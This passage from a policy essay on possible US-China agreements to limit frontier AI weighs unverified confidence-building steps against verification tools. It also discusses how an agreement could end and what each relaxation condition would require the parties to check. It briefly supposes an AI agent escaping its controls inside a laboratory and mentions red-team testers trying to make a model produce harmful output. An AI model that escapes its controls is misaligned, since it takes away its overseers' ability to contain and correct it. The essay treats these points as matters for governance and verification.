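Some specialists would start with measures that need no verification, because those are the only ones Washington and Beijing might accept soon. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that New START expired in February, and that the great powers show little interest in new arms control and are reluctant to limit AI while its military value is uncertain. But neither government wants an accidental war started by an AI system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,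 quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, similarly recommends small practical steps over sweeping frameworks.

Their best historical evidence comes from Europe. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, but gave no state the right to inspect them. In 1986 a follow-up agreement in Stockholm added on-site inspections, which Moscow had long resisted, and the INF Treaty followed a year later. An agreement that only asks for notice can therefore lead to verification. But this took 11 years, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 may explain the change better than the habit of exchanging notices does.

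Others would build verification tools first. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries unable to check each other will assume their rivals are cheating and cheat too, so a limit isn't possible until the tools exist. A country can start building them without a rival's consent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a dedicated verification project, so that it could still switch from racing to an agreement if it and its rival both came to see the race as too dangerous. Fist and colleagues include verification research among the policies they expect to be worth their modest cost even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than they fear.

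Countries without leading AI companies could help. The Lowy Institute suggests Australia, which has no such companies to favour and no programme that could use a rival's secrets. Beijing wouldn't see Australia as neutral, though, because it is allied with the United States. Australia already hosts 21 monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is good evidence that countries can build a verification system before a ban is in force. It is also a warning, because the ban still isn't in force 30 years after the UN adopted the text. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

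Governments can also use the wait for better verification tools as an excuse to delay a limit. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that wanted a limit soon could offer more access.

A third worry, which even War on the Rocks shares, is that easy talks will replace limits. Leaders can announce a dialogue, take credit for it and move on to tariffs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that the longer governments wait to set limits, the more likely AI chips are to spread and AI is to speed up its own development. Either could make a limit impossible to monitor.

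The record on nuclear control supports this worry. Twenty months after Biden and Xi made their statement, the Arms Control Association found no active talks on putting the principle into practice. Four months after that, Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding without writing it down. But the record doesn't show that the first statement prevented a stronger commitment, because none was close to agreement in 2024.

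Countries can start with unverified measures and build verification tools at the same time, since diplomats can set up a channel while engineers test monitors. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want a far stricter agreement than anyone else cited here, sketch what they call a hypothetical path to it that begins with transparency and a joint declaration. To keep the talks from replacing limits, the first agreement could include a promise to test verification tools by a set date. For example, each country might agree to let the other's engineers try to defeat a monitor on a cluster of 1,000 chips within 12 months, using only public models and data. Both governments and the public would know if the date passed without a trial.

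### How the agreement ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks which conditions should allow the parties to loosen a limit on training compute. He calls these *relaxation conditions*. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

The agreement's purpose determines which clauses need the most checking. If the two governments mainly want to avoid an accidental war, the incident channel matters most and they could drop the training limits. If they want to prevent superintelligence, a training limit of 10^27 FLOP is far too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24, which 290 of the chips in the earlier example could complete in 100 days, so inspectors would have to find clusters a thousandth of the size.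 If the purpose is to gain time for safety research, each side will also want to know that the other is doing that research.

The way the agreement ends creates further things to check.

| What loosens or ends the limits | How verifiable Finke rates it | What the parties would also need to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | High | Whether anyone is preparing to race on the day after |
| Withdrawal because of extraordinary events | Low | Whether the events happened, and what the departing state is building |
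| A period without AI incidents | High | Whether anyone has hidden an incident or staged one |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | Medium | Whether the research and test results are genuine |
| A joint global AI project | High | Whether members are still working outside it |

The rating for a period without incidents looks too high for this agreement. Finke reasons that existing liability systems can measure the damage from AI incidents. That works when a hospital's computers fail, but not when an AI agent escapes its controls inside a laboratory and harms nobody. A government that wanted the limits to end would have a new reason to hide such an event. As Finke notes, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Incident reporting would then need serious verification, even though the wording of the clause hadn't changed.

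A condition based on safety progress would do the same to the clauses on shared research and evaluation. Finke considers giving paid testers a fixed time to make a capable model produce harmful output, and loosening the compute limit if none succeeds. In one such exercise, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing such a test could raise the limit for everyone, the parties would have to agree on the testers and the time allowed, and they could no longer rely on a government's own statement that its model had passed.

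A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it encourages developers to spend the last year buying chips and saving up better methods. Finke warns that the parties may have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. In the eight-clause agreement, the research cap would matter more as the date approached. Finke's own proposal has the same problem. He would let the agreement run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for loosening it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

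Early withdrawal needs its own checks. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a developer has built a large data centre so far. He wants members to be free to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. But the remaining members would also get only four months' warning of a rival's departure, so they would need to know at all times how many chips that rival had.

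Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under the remaining states' supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sabotage or military strikes. The longer notice gives the others more time, but the most intrusive inspections would fall in the year when the inspected state had least reason to cooperate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that worried parties could install switches in each other's data centres beforehand, so that either could shut down the other's chips. Each side would then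 have to verify that the switch its rival installed could only shut down chips.
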